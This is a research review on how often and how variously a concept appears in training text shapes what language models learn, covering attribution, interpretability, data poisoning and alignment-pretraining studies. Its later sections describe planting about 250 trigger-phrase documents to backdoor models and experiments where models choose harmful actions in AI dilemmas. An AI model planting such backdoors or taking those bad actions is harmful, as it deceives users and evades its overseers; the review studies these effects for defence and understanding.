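Kowal and colleagues applied the method to traits such as malice and flattery, in finetuning rather than pretraining. A trait like malice shows up in a model's tone across many topics, and it's unclear whether an academic concept would have an equally usable direction. If it does, the method would allow a fairer comparison of varied texts, since a textbook chapter and a court opinion that share few words could both score highly for the same concept.

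### Using attribution to compare counts with contexts

Someone deciding whether to publish or collect more text on a concept needs to know how the next document will affect the model, which a ranking of past influence doesn't show. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this central to its argument about how to judge the field. It proposes using attribution to identify properties that make text useful, and having developers test those properties on new data. It argues that the value of a change in the data depends on the model's current state, the rest of the training data and how much training remains. A page that taught a model a concept early on may teach it nothing later, while an advanced treatment may become useful only after the model has learned the basics.

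Document scores can be a poor guide to which training data to remove. In their main example, Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents behind toxic output in a model with 160 million weights. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed together local toxic passages, common function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. When the researchers penalised about 2% of tokens instead of deleting whole documents, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. This is a reason to doubt that studies of repetition should always count documents.

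Matlin and colleagues also set a demanding standard. Criteria found through attribution should outperform data selection methods that normally need less compute, when both are given the same total compute, including the compute used to find the criteria. They report no experiments of their own, and say that their position fails if attribution can't meet this standard. The standard is sensible for developers, but less suited to someone who only wants to understand why a model knows something, since an explanation can be correct without being the most compute-efficient way to choose data.

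The attribution studies support the view that models learn from a wider range of contexts than counts of explicit statements capture. Larger models respond to shared themes and procedures, and in smaller models, texts about only half of a fact can affect whether the model recalls it. But these findings don't show that variety matters more than repetition. Influence scores undervalue repeated texts because the other copies can replace any one of them, and they undervalue well-learned facts because their gradients have shrunk. Queries based on a single output overvalue texts that share its wording. These biases distort the results in different ways, and none of the studies measures their combined effect.

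None of these studies compares the influence of a group of copies with the influence of an equally large group of varied texts, either. In Matlin and colleagues' terms, variety of context is a candidate property, which needs a trial on new data. Lee and colleagues already ran such a trial, without influence scores, when they compared equal budgets of copies and retellings. Attribution could improve on their experiment by identifying which kinds of explanation a particular model still lacks, so researchers could choose the retellings before paying for the training run.

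## What frequency and variety leave inside the model

Attribution methods link training texts to a model's outputs, but they don't show what the model stored. Two models could answer the same questions equally well even if one had stored a concept as separate word associations and the other had stored it in a form it could reuse in any context. Interpretability researchers try to distinguish these cases by examining a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. Most of their evidence about training data concerns mention counts, but the smaller body of evidence on variety comes from experiments that control the training text.

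### A country and its capital

As a model reads "The capital of France is", each layer turns the word "France" into a new list of numbers, called a vector. Let $s$ be this vector at a middle layer, and let $o$ be the vector at the last layer from which the model predicts "Paris". Many layers of complicated computation separate the two. For some relations, though, one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ approximate all of it:

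$$o \approx W s + b$$

If a single map with matrix $W$ and vector $b$ works for capitals, it takes France to Paris, Japan to Tokyo and Peru to Lima. Researchers call this a linear representation of the relation. It suggests that the model has learned a general "capital of" operation, because unrelated memories would require a different map for each country.

Evan Hernandez and colleagues (2024) worked out how to find $W$ and $b$ in a trained model. Let $F$ be the model's full computation from $s$ to $o$. Close to the vector $s_i$ of an example country,

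$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + W(s - s_i) \qquad\text{where}\qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\bigg|_{s_i}$$

The matrix records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes. Researchers average over eight examples to get one $W$ and one $b$ for the whole relation, then try them on other countries.

They score the result in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map gives the same answer as the model. It can be high for a bad reason early in training, when a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. Causality is a harder test that runs the map backwards. To make the model answer "Rome" for France, researchers calculate the necessary change in France's vector,

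$$\Delta s = W^{+}(o_{\text{Rome}} - o_{\text{Paris}})$$

where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$. They add $\Delta s$ partway through the computation and let the remaining layers run as usual. The causality score is how often such edits switch the model's prediction to the other answer.

### Co-occurrence and linearity

Models represent some relations much more linearly than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether training frequency explains the difference. They studied OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights and GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion. All three have public training data. For the OLMo models, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for about 10,000 names and counted how often the two halves of a fact appeared in the same training sequence. They did this for eight saved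 copies of the models, the earliest saved after 41 billion tokens of training, and measured linearity in each copy for 24 relations, such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive.

A relation's causality score correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subject-object pairs co-occurred. The correlation was weaker for counts of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). Causality scores averaged above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had co-occurred at least about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. This threshold was lower for larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

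Relations that passed the co-occurrence threshold early had strong linear maps early, even in the copy of the model saved after 41 billion tokens. This suggests that linearity came from more co-occurrences rather than longer training. A researcher looking only at finished models couldn't separate the two, because counts grow as training continues.

The threshold applies to a relation's average, so individual facts need not meet it. Bhutan and Thimphu may occur together far less often than France and Paris, but a mapping from countries to capitals learned mostly from famous countries could still work for Bhutan. Training on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented celebrities similarly made facts about other people easier to extract.

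A model can also recall a fact without a linear map. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although the causality score for that relation was only 44% and the stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. Merullo and colleagues do not identify the other method the model must use for these facts.

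The correlation fell to 0.42 for eight commonsense relations, such as the one between a fruit and its outside colour, perhaps because counting pairs of words doesn't work as well for this kind of knowledge. A text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase "researching history". Many abstract concepts would have the same problem.

### Count and variety in the same number

The design doesn't separate mention count from variety, because the two rise together in natural text, as they did in Kandpal and colleagues' document counts. Merullo and colleagues say they didn't examine how texts presented the facts. They speculate that presentation has little effect, partly because the correlation with frequency is so strong, but variety could produce the same correlation.

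Using probes, Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies changed where a model stores a fact. This is a reason for doubt, although they weren't testing for the kind of linear map that Merullo and colleagues measured.

The relations also differ in ways unrelated to frequency. Countries and capitals match one to one, whereas many stars share a constellation. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about frequency, because testing one would require retraining the models on altered text. Their search tool records the position of every name, so other researchers could compare pairs that appear in varied sentences with equally frequent pairs that appear in fixed lists.

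### Estimating a corpus from a model

If frequency leaves a trace in a model, researchers might be able to work backwards and estimate how often a secret training corpus mentions something. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to do this from the linearity scores. They then applied it to a model it hadn't been fitted on. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count:

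| Estimate | From linearity scores | From answer probabilities and accuracy | Always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single names, GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Single names, OLMo | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Pairs of names, GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Pairs of names, OLMo | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method works moderately well for single names, especially in GPT-J. For pairs in OLMo, it hardly improves on guessing the average count, because most counts are close to it.

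Some individual errors are very large. The method estimated 3.0 million mentions for Australia, which had 3.6 million, but nearly a million for the constellation Boötes, which had 2,817. It estimated 5,826 mentions for Princess Diana when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry, against a true count of 27,094. An earlier version of the work, *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, describes the signal as "weak but significant", which seems fair. Some of the error could come from differences in variety, since the forest learned to predict only counts.

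### Features and the dictionaries that find them

Linear maps describe relations between things. To look for single concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and rebuilds each activation vector $x$ from a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the strengths $f_i$, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Each direction is called a feature, and people label it by reading the texts that activate it most.

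In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the text was in English, Japanese or Greek. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model's answers described the model itself as the bridge.

They then asked what determines whether a dictionary has a feature for a concept. They chose 100 to 200 one-word concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they checked whether any of the five most active features responded specifically to it, and compared the results with how often the word occurred in text similar to the dictionary's training data.

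Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones usually didn't. The cutoff moved with the size of the dictionary. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of features in use}}$$

The largest dictionary had only about 12 million features in use, so its cutoff was a little rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. The researchers extrapolated that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion features in use.

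By that rule, a dictionary would need about 3.5 billion features to include one for concept B, the invented sociology idea with 1,680 mentions after deduplication in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Its absence from a smaller dictionary would be almost no evidence of whether the model had learned it.

### What the model represents and what the tool finds

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A model can also represent a specific place by combining broader features. For instance, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City.

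The dictionary's own training favours common concepts. A feature that responds to a rare concept reduces the error on very few texts, so a dictionary with limited room for features reduces the error more by representing a common concept instead. Gu and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why models fail to learn rare facts. Anthropic's researchers couldn't tell whether their result came from the model's training or the dictionary's, because both used much the same mixture of text.

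The number of features for a concept is no better a measure of how richly the model represents it. San Francisco had one feature in the smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, although the model was the same each time. Feature labels can also be misleading. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. Most of those activations are weak, and Anthropic's researchers found that features were less specific when they were weakly active.

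Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model small enough to inspect without a dictionary. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) varied how often each feature occurred in the input and counted the neurons that responded to only one feature. The share of such neurons peaked when a feature was present about 3% of the time, and fell when features were more common or very rare. The drop for very rare features was partly because the model learned slowly from so few examples, and training it longer with a weaker pull on the weights towards zero reduced the drop somewhat.

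Frequency changed the model's encoding in this experiment, but raising it didn't always make the encoding cleaner. The researchers changed the frequency of all the features together, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one concept becomes more common than the rest.

### Tracing a mechanism to training texts

Correlations between counts and features can't show which texts created a feature. Kowal and colleagues' Concept Influence traces directions in a model's activations to finetuning examples. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, trace a component of a model to its pretraining text. They use the ordinary influence formula but restrict it to the component's own weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$, and replace the test loss with a measure $f_{\text{probe}}$ of how well the component does its job:

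$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^{\top}\, H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}$$

Their main subject is the induction head, a component that continues patterns. If a text contains "Anya Forger" and later "Anya", an induction head raises the probability that "Forger" comes next. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, the most influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML files with recurring tags, LaTeX source and a meaningless string of four letters repeated many times.

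Chen and colleagues then tested the scores by retraining. Removing the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the induction heads, while duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random texts had little effect. This is causal evidence that particular training texts affect how induction heads form.

Duplicates clearly help here, but the experiment doesn't show that they help more than variety, because nobody compared them with an equal amount of new text of the same type. The repetition that matters most is *within* a text, where each recurring tag is another chance to practise copying. The team also had a language model identify the patterns in the influential texts and write programs to generate new texts with the same patterns. The new texts sped up the formation of induction heads too, at every model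 size tested, so the exact documents weren't essential.

Models with the extra or missing texts eventually reached similar induction scores. The heads even improved somewhat when the team ignored a random 95% of the training texts. The influential texts mostly affected how quickly the heads formed, and many other texts contributed to the same mechanism.

Models may learn concepts differently from how they develop induction heads. Almost any text with a repeated phrase can help train an induction head, but far fewer texts help a model learn an idea in sociology. Chen and colleagues report only preliminary tests on sparse autoencoder features, so they haven't yet established which texts give a model its feature for a named concept.

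### Transplanting parts between models

The best evidence that variety changes a model's internals comes from Behnia and colleagues, who varied the number of templates per fact while keeping exposure equal. To find where low-diversity models fail, they swapped parts between a model trained on one template per fact and a model trained on nine.

They started with the unembedding layer, the final layer, which turns a model's last vector into a score for each possible token. They froze the rest of the network (its body) and retrained only that layer from scratch:

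| Data for the body | Data for the final layer | Performance in new templates |
|---|---|---|
| One template per fact | Nine templates per fact | Hardly improved |
| Nine templates per fact | One template per fact | Perfect |

Training the final layer on varied data didn't repair a body that had learned from one template per fact. But a body trained on varied data worked well even with a final layer that had seen little variety. When the team unfroze that body and continued training on one template per fact, its performance fell, so a good encoding can deteriorate if later text is too uniform.

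Next, they trained new models on one template per fact but gave each one frozen parts from the high-diversity model. With only the token embeddings transplanted (the vectors a model first assigns to tokens), a new model could put facts in the right positions and follow the pattern of the other tokens in new templates. Imposing the high-diversity model's attention patterns, which control how much the model draws on each earlier token, had a similar effect. But neither change restored recall of the facts, which also required the high-diversity model's final layer. Transplanting the final layer alone didn't help.

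The final layer is also the reason variety slows learning. When the researchers started with a well-trained final layer and kept it frozen, models learned facts at about the same pace regardless of how many templates each fact appeared in.

The successful model had already learned the facts in nine of the ten templates, so its transplanted embeddings and final layer may have carried some of that knowledge. The results show which parts of the network low diversity damages, and that the rest can work with uniform data once those parts are well trained. But they don't show that parts trained on varied text about *other* facts would help as much.

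### Weight changes and the compression claim

Lee and colleagues looked for traces of variety in a much larger model. They compared OLMo 2 7B's weights before and after it trained on copies, on paraphrases, or on paraphrases mixed with auxiliary views. They examined the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights and which earlier work links to stored facts. One of their measures is the relative size of the change,

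$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{before}} \rVert}$$

and another is the change in the direction of the weights. On both measures, paraphrases moved the weights most, the mixture with auxiliary views moved them less, and copies moved them least.

All three kinds of text changed the middle and final layers most. The mixture changed those layers more than copies did, and changed roughly layers 16 to 24 less. Because the mixture contained paraphrases as well as auxiliary views, this comparison doesn't show whether the views alone caused the shift.

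Lee and colleagues interpret these results as compression. In their view, a model uses weight changes to absorb the different wordings of paraphrases, while different framings let it form a more general encoding that overwrites less. This is consistent with the finding that training on the mixture led to more correct answers than training on paraphrases alone.

But a smaller change in weights doesn't by itself mean a better representation. Copies produced the smallest change and led to lower accuracy than the mixture. In the 1B model, the mixture changed the weights slightly less than copies did almost everywhere, yet the model gained little from auxiliary views. The 7B model's weights also kept changing after its performance levelled off at about step 50, so a large part of the change had little to do with learning the documents.

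The size of a change can be small for several reasons. If training takes steps $u_1, u_2, \dots$, the squared length of the total change is

$$\Big\lVert \sum_t u_t \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_t \lVert u_t \rVert^2 + 2\sum_{t<r} u_t \cdot u_r$$

A small total has three possible explanations, and the total alone can't distinguish between them. The steps may be small, as when a model has memorised a text and has little left to learn from it. Large steps may point in different directions and partly cancel. Or a few well-directed steps may have been enough, which is the only case that resembles compression.

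Whether repetition or variety changes the weights more may also depend on the training setup. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models on one example at a time, repeating a sentence changed the weights more than varied examples did. Lee and colleagues warn that the size of a weight change does not measure how well a model has learned. They use this point to explain why paraphrases can change the weights more without teaching the model more, but by the same reasoning, a small change is not evidence of good learning. Their comparison also leaves out the model trained on auxiliary views alone, which had the best accuracy.

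Researchers could test compression more directly by keeping only the largest components of each weight change and measuring how much accuracy remains. If auxiliary views produce a more compact encoding, a model trained on them should keep more of its accuracy. Restoring the original weights in layers 16 to 24 would show whether the shift between layers matters.

### Which findings are causal

Merullo and colleagues' causality score shows that the linear map affects the model's answers, as when editing France's vector produces "Rome". It doesn't show that frequent co-occurrence created the map. Anthropic's experiment with the bridge feature has the same limit. Both experiments changed the model's internals, but finding out where an encoding came from requires changing the training text.

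| Evidence | Changed the training text | Changed the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's dictionaries | No | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Behnia and colleagues | Yes | Yes |

In large models, a concept's frequency is therefore still known only to correlate with how it is encoded. Lee and colleagues' choice of text caused the differences in weight changes, but the link between those differences and better answers is a correlation. Only Behnia and colleagues intervened on both the training data and the model's internals, in four-layer models trained on artificial tokens.

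Researchers could test frequency and variety together with existing methods. They could train models on invented biographies, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, giving some models one version per person and others five, with the same total exposure. They could then measure how linear the map from person to birthplace is in each model. If the maps were equally linear, Merullo and colleagues would be right that presentation hardly matters. If only the varied biographies produced a linear map, Merullo and colleagues' thresholds of 1,000 to 4,000 co-occurrences would partly reflect how many different contexts a pair has appeared in by the time it becomes that common in natural text.

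## How much planted or copied text changes a model's behaviour

Most of the controlled experiments tested what a model could recall or infer from its training text. Training text can also change what a model does, such as which side it favours in a political answer or which action it chooses in a dilemma. Researchers have studied this by planting documents in training data and by auditing text that governments and propagandists have already spread online. In both cases, the effect of a given number of documents depends heavily on how much other text covers the same point.

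### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Anyone can publish text online in the hope that developers will train on it. Security researchers call this poisoning when the aim is to make a model misbehave. They used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

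The planted documents taught models one narrow response, producing gibberish after a particular trigger phrase. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens per weight, and included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents in the training data. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeat runs and runs with half or twice as much ordinary text.

The models didn't learn the response from 100 documents, but models of every size learned it from 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about the same.

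Success also depended on the number of planted documents rather than their share of the training data when the team trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In a finetuning experiment with a different response to the trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

These results seem to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that models hardly learn facts below a certain frequency relative to other text. The 13-billion-weight model's training data contained one planted document per billion tokens on average, which is rarer than the invented biographies that Gu and colleagues' models failed to learn. But the 13-billion-weight model was far larger, and Gu and colleagues' theory predicts a lower threshold for larger models. It also had only one rule to learn, rather than hundreds of thousands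 of facts competing for its capacity.

Further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted language switch. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether responses planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they don't know whether planting more complex behaviour would take more documents.

### Why a trigger phrase is unlike a familiar concept

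A trigger of this kind occurs practically nowhere else in the training data. As with the conflicting cake temperatures, a model with no other clue does best to match the frequencies in its training text. If $n$ planted texts follow a phrase with an unusual response and $m$ ordinary texts follow it with something else, the unusual response should get a probability of $n/(n+m)$. The size of the rest of the corpus doesn't appear in this formula. Billions of tokens about cookery and football have no direct bearing on what follows a phrase they never contain. For 250 planted texts, the formula gives:

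| Ordinary texts with the same phrase | Probability of the planted response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 250 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

A famous concept is like the case in the last row, while an obscure one may be closer to the second. Concept B, the invented idea in sociology, has 420 documents after deduplication. If someone added 250 documents that all misdescribed it in the same way, they would make up 37% of the model's training documents about it.

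The formula gives the value that the model's probability approaches after enough exposure, so it doesn't explain why 100 documents failed. A model initially assigns a high probability to ordinary text after any phrase, and it needs a number of updates to learn an exception. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of successive updates matters, because their models needed more planted documents when many of those documents fell in the same batch.

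The lack of competing text therefore best explains why so few documents were enough, while the number of documents explains why 250 worked and 100 didn't. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false claim in models whose earlier training contradicted it. The comparison is loose, since they used finetuning and a belief is more complicated than an automatic response. The planting experiments give no evidence about variety, because Souly and colleagues changed the number and timing of the documents but not how much they differed from one another.

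### State media in training data

Governments that control the press can place the same text in many publications at once and remove competing text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of this control in training data and in models' answers. They collected 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government-written scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

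They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from web crawls, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most had reached the dataset through other websites.

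The overall share understates the possible influence on political answers. Among documents that mentioned China's political leaders and institutions, between 3.3% and 24% overlapped with state-coordinated articles, depending on the name. A model may draw on these documents when asked about a leader.

Commercial models had probably trained on this material as well. When Waight and colleagues gave models the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated media, the models completed 3% to almost 10% of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. These completions are evidence of memorisation, but they don't by themselves show any effect on opinions.

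To test for such an effect, the team continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with the same mix of topics and dates, and a third on other Chinese web pages. They then gave all three the same English-language training as assistants. The team asked 144 questions about China and compared each answer with that of a model without the extra Chinese text.

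After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the model trained on the same number of ordinary web pages answered that it is an autocratic state.

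The three versions were trained on equal numbers of documents, so the number of documents can't explain why scripted news had the strongest effect. Repeated phrasing may explain it, since scripts reuse the same phrases and Slocum and colleagues found that consistent documents implant beliefs more firmly. But scripted articles may also contain more praise for the government. To separate the effect of wording from that of content, researchers could train one model on the original scripts and another on paraphrases that make the same claims equally strongly.

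### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues couldn't change the training data of commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question about half the time.

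The team also found this pattern beyond China, in a study of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its main language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government in the country's own language relative to English. They report that this and the Chinese results also held for newer models.

A simple explanation is that a question in English draws more on English text, where a government's account of itself competes with many others, while a question in Chinese draws more on text from which censors have removed some of the competing accounts. But these comparisons are correlational, and people writing in Chinese might be more favourable to China without any scripts. Ordinary Chinese web pages moved Llama 2 in the same direction, even after the team excluded documents that matched state media.

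Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of a particular kind of text, words its main ideas consistently, and publishes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Producing a large amount of text raises the count, and publishing in a scarce language means there is less competing text. Consistent wording is close to the opposite of variety. For state media, having many of the documents on a topic and few competing ones explains the results better than variety does.

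Some languages fit the last condition much better than Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts state media's share of web training data at up to 17.8% for Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics. The paper justifies this by arguing that Russian law suppresses alternatives to the state's view, which is therefore overrepresented in the remaining text. Collecting more of that text would add documents but not the suppressed views.

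### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that some researchers suspect of publishing more for AI systems than for people. Its 150 domains have published about 3.6 million articles, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the sites, which do no reporting of their own, as collecting material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The millions of articles may therefore trace back to far fewer sources.

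Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Ten leading chatbots repeated the Moscow-based network's false claims in about 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, 48.2% of answers identified the claim as disinformation and 18.2% were inconclusive.

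Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running four copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four of the 34 answers that cited a Pravda site used it to support the claim, and most of the others either warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation.

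The choice of questions explains at least some of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for relying on obscure prompts and for not publishing the full set or its rules for classifying answers. They also accuse it of mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged, though the published breakdown has a separate category for debunking. In their own audit, 14 of the 34 citations came in answers to NewsGuard's very specific prompts, and the other 20 in answers to prompts the team wrote to match details found only in Pravda stories. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced no citations.

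They conclude that chatbots cite the network because of data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. They also conclude that there is little evidence of "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models. They argue that successful grooming would produce citations across all kinds of prompt.

That test is weaker than it looks, because flooding should also work best where no other text competes with it. The 250 planted documents succeeded under those conditions. Data voids and grooming can both be real, since a data void explains why a text has influence, while grooming is a claim about why somebody published it. Alyukov and colleagues note that someone may create a void artificially. Their audit used 13 prompts, which is too few to estimate how often ordinary users get false answers. But it supports lack of competing text as the best explanation for when the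 network's pages appear, since the network's enormous output made little difference on well-covered topics.

### Live search and deduplication

A chatbot can draw on a web page that changed its weights during training, or on one that a search tool fetches and puts in the prompt after the user asks a question. All four chatbots in Alyukov and colleagues' audit could search the web. A citation of a Pravda site is therefore evidence that the chatbot found the page, but not that training on the network's articles changed the model.

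The audit can't show whether an uncited false claim came from a model's training data or from search. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave about two thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but Copilot produced nearly all the citations of Pravda sites. Auditors could separate the two sources by repeating the questions with search switched off, or by asking about claims that first appeared after a model's training data ended.

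The number of copies matters differently in search because a search tool passes only a few pages to the model. A single page can determine the answer if it is the only one that matches the question. Thousands of copies might help a false story fill more of the results, but they don't change the model's weights unless a developer trains on them. Slocum and colleagues' simulated searches had a strong effect without any repetition in training.

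Deduplicating the training data should remove most word-for-word copies on the network's 150 domains. It would be less effective against translations, which share no strings of words with the original, and against state-scripted paragraphs inside otherwise different pages. Some of the documents Waight and colleagues matched seem to copy only parts of an article, and a program that compares whole documents could easily miss them. A developer who gives extra weight to widely copied pages would restore some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

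Deduplication makes a model less likely to learn a claim, because the claim appears less often in the training data, but it doesn't add text that contradicts the claim. Even after perfect deduplication, if one account of an alleged laboratory in Armenia remains and no other source discusses the laboratory, nothing in the training data contradicts that account.

### Stories about how AI behaves

Training data also contains a lot of writing about AI, much of it about machines that deceive or harm people. Some researchers worry that a model trained on these stories will behave like the machines in them once it is told that it is an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

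One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two others were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, while the other's showed AI systems behaving well and explained why those systems rejected the alternative. Both sets covered the same 2,671 scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 documents per scenario.

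The team then described scenarios to the models and offered two actions. The table gives how often each model chose the bad one, for scenarios that the added documents had covered and for others taken from AI safety textbooks:

| Training text | Covered scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
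| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about well-behaved AI had a very large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover, while the same amount of text about badly behaved AI had a small effect, and only on the scenarios it covered. That small effect, a rise from 45% to 51%, might reflect indecision more than a preference for bad behaviour, since a model choosing at random would score 50%.

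The effect of the good examples lasted through later training as an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on extra bad examples ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that later training discouraged.

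The amount of text alone explains little of the change in behaviour. Equal amounts of good and bad examples had very different effects, and adding examples late could largely make up for using fewer of them. Tice and colleagues trained one model on good examples only at the very end of pretraining, using about an eleventh as many tokens. After assistant training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout pretraining.

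The experiment can't show whether variety mattered. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The team changed the presence, message and timing of the text, but didn't compare this mix with copies or with documents of a single kind.

Lack of competing text is a better explanation, but only if "competing" means text about the same kind of choice. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and the team added only 1%, yet the added text outweighed the flagged text. Adding good examples worked about as well whether or not the flagged text was removed. Most ordinary writing about AI probably doesn't compete directly with a document in which an assistant faces a specific dilemma and explains its decision.

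### Behaviour further from the training text

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason on mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

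On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, all three averaged about the same score. The researchers suggest that the documents may have made AI misconduct more salient, however the stories ended. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

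So the added text mainly changed behaviour in situations close to those it described. The drop from 45% to 9% may therefore not hold in other situations, since Tice and colleagues tested only single questions with two options.

### When a few examples outweigh millions of tokens

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested added documents directly against other training data. In their invented setting, a model chooses ships for trading runs. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. They trained existing models, the largest with about 110 billion weights, on one set or the other.

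Next they finetuned the models on 8,192 examples of the task. In the first version, the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice, so the examples were equally consistent with either. In the second version, they replaced 164 examples (2%) with cases in which the right answer followed the motive that the documents had *not* taught. They then tested the largest model on new cases where the two motives conflicted:

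| Documents (190 million tokens) | Followed the documents, no conflicting examples | With 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
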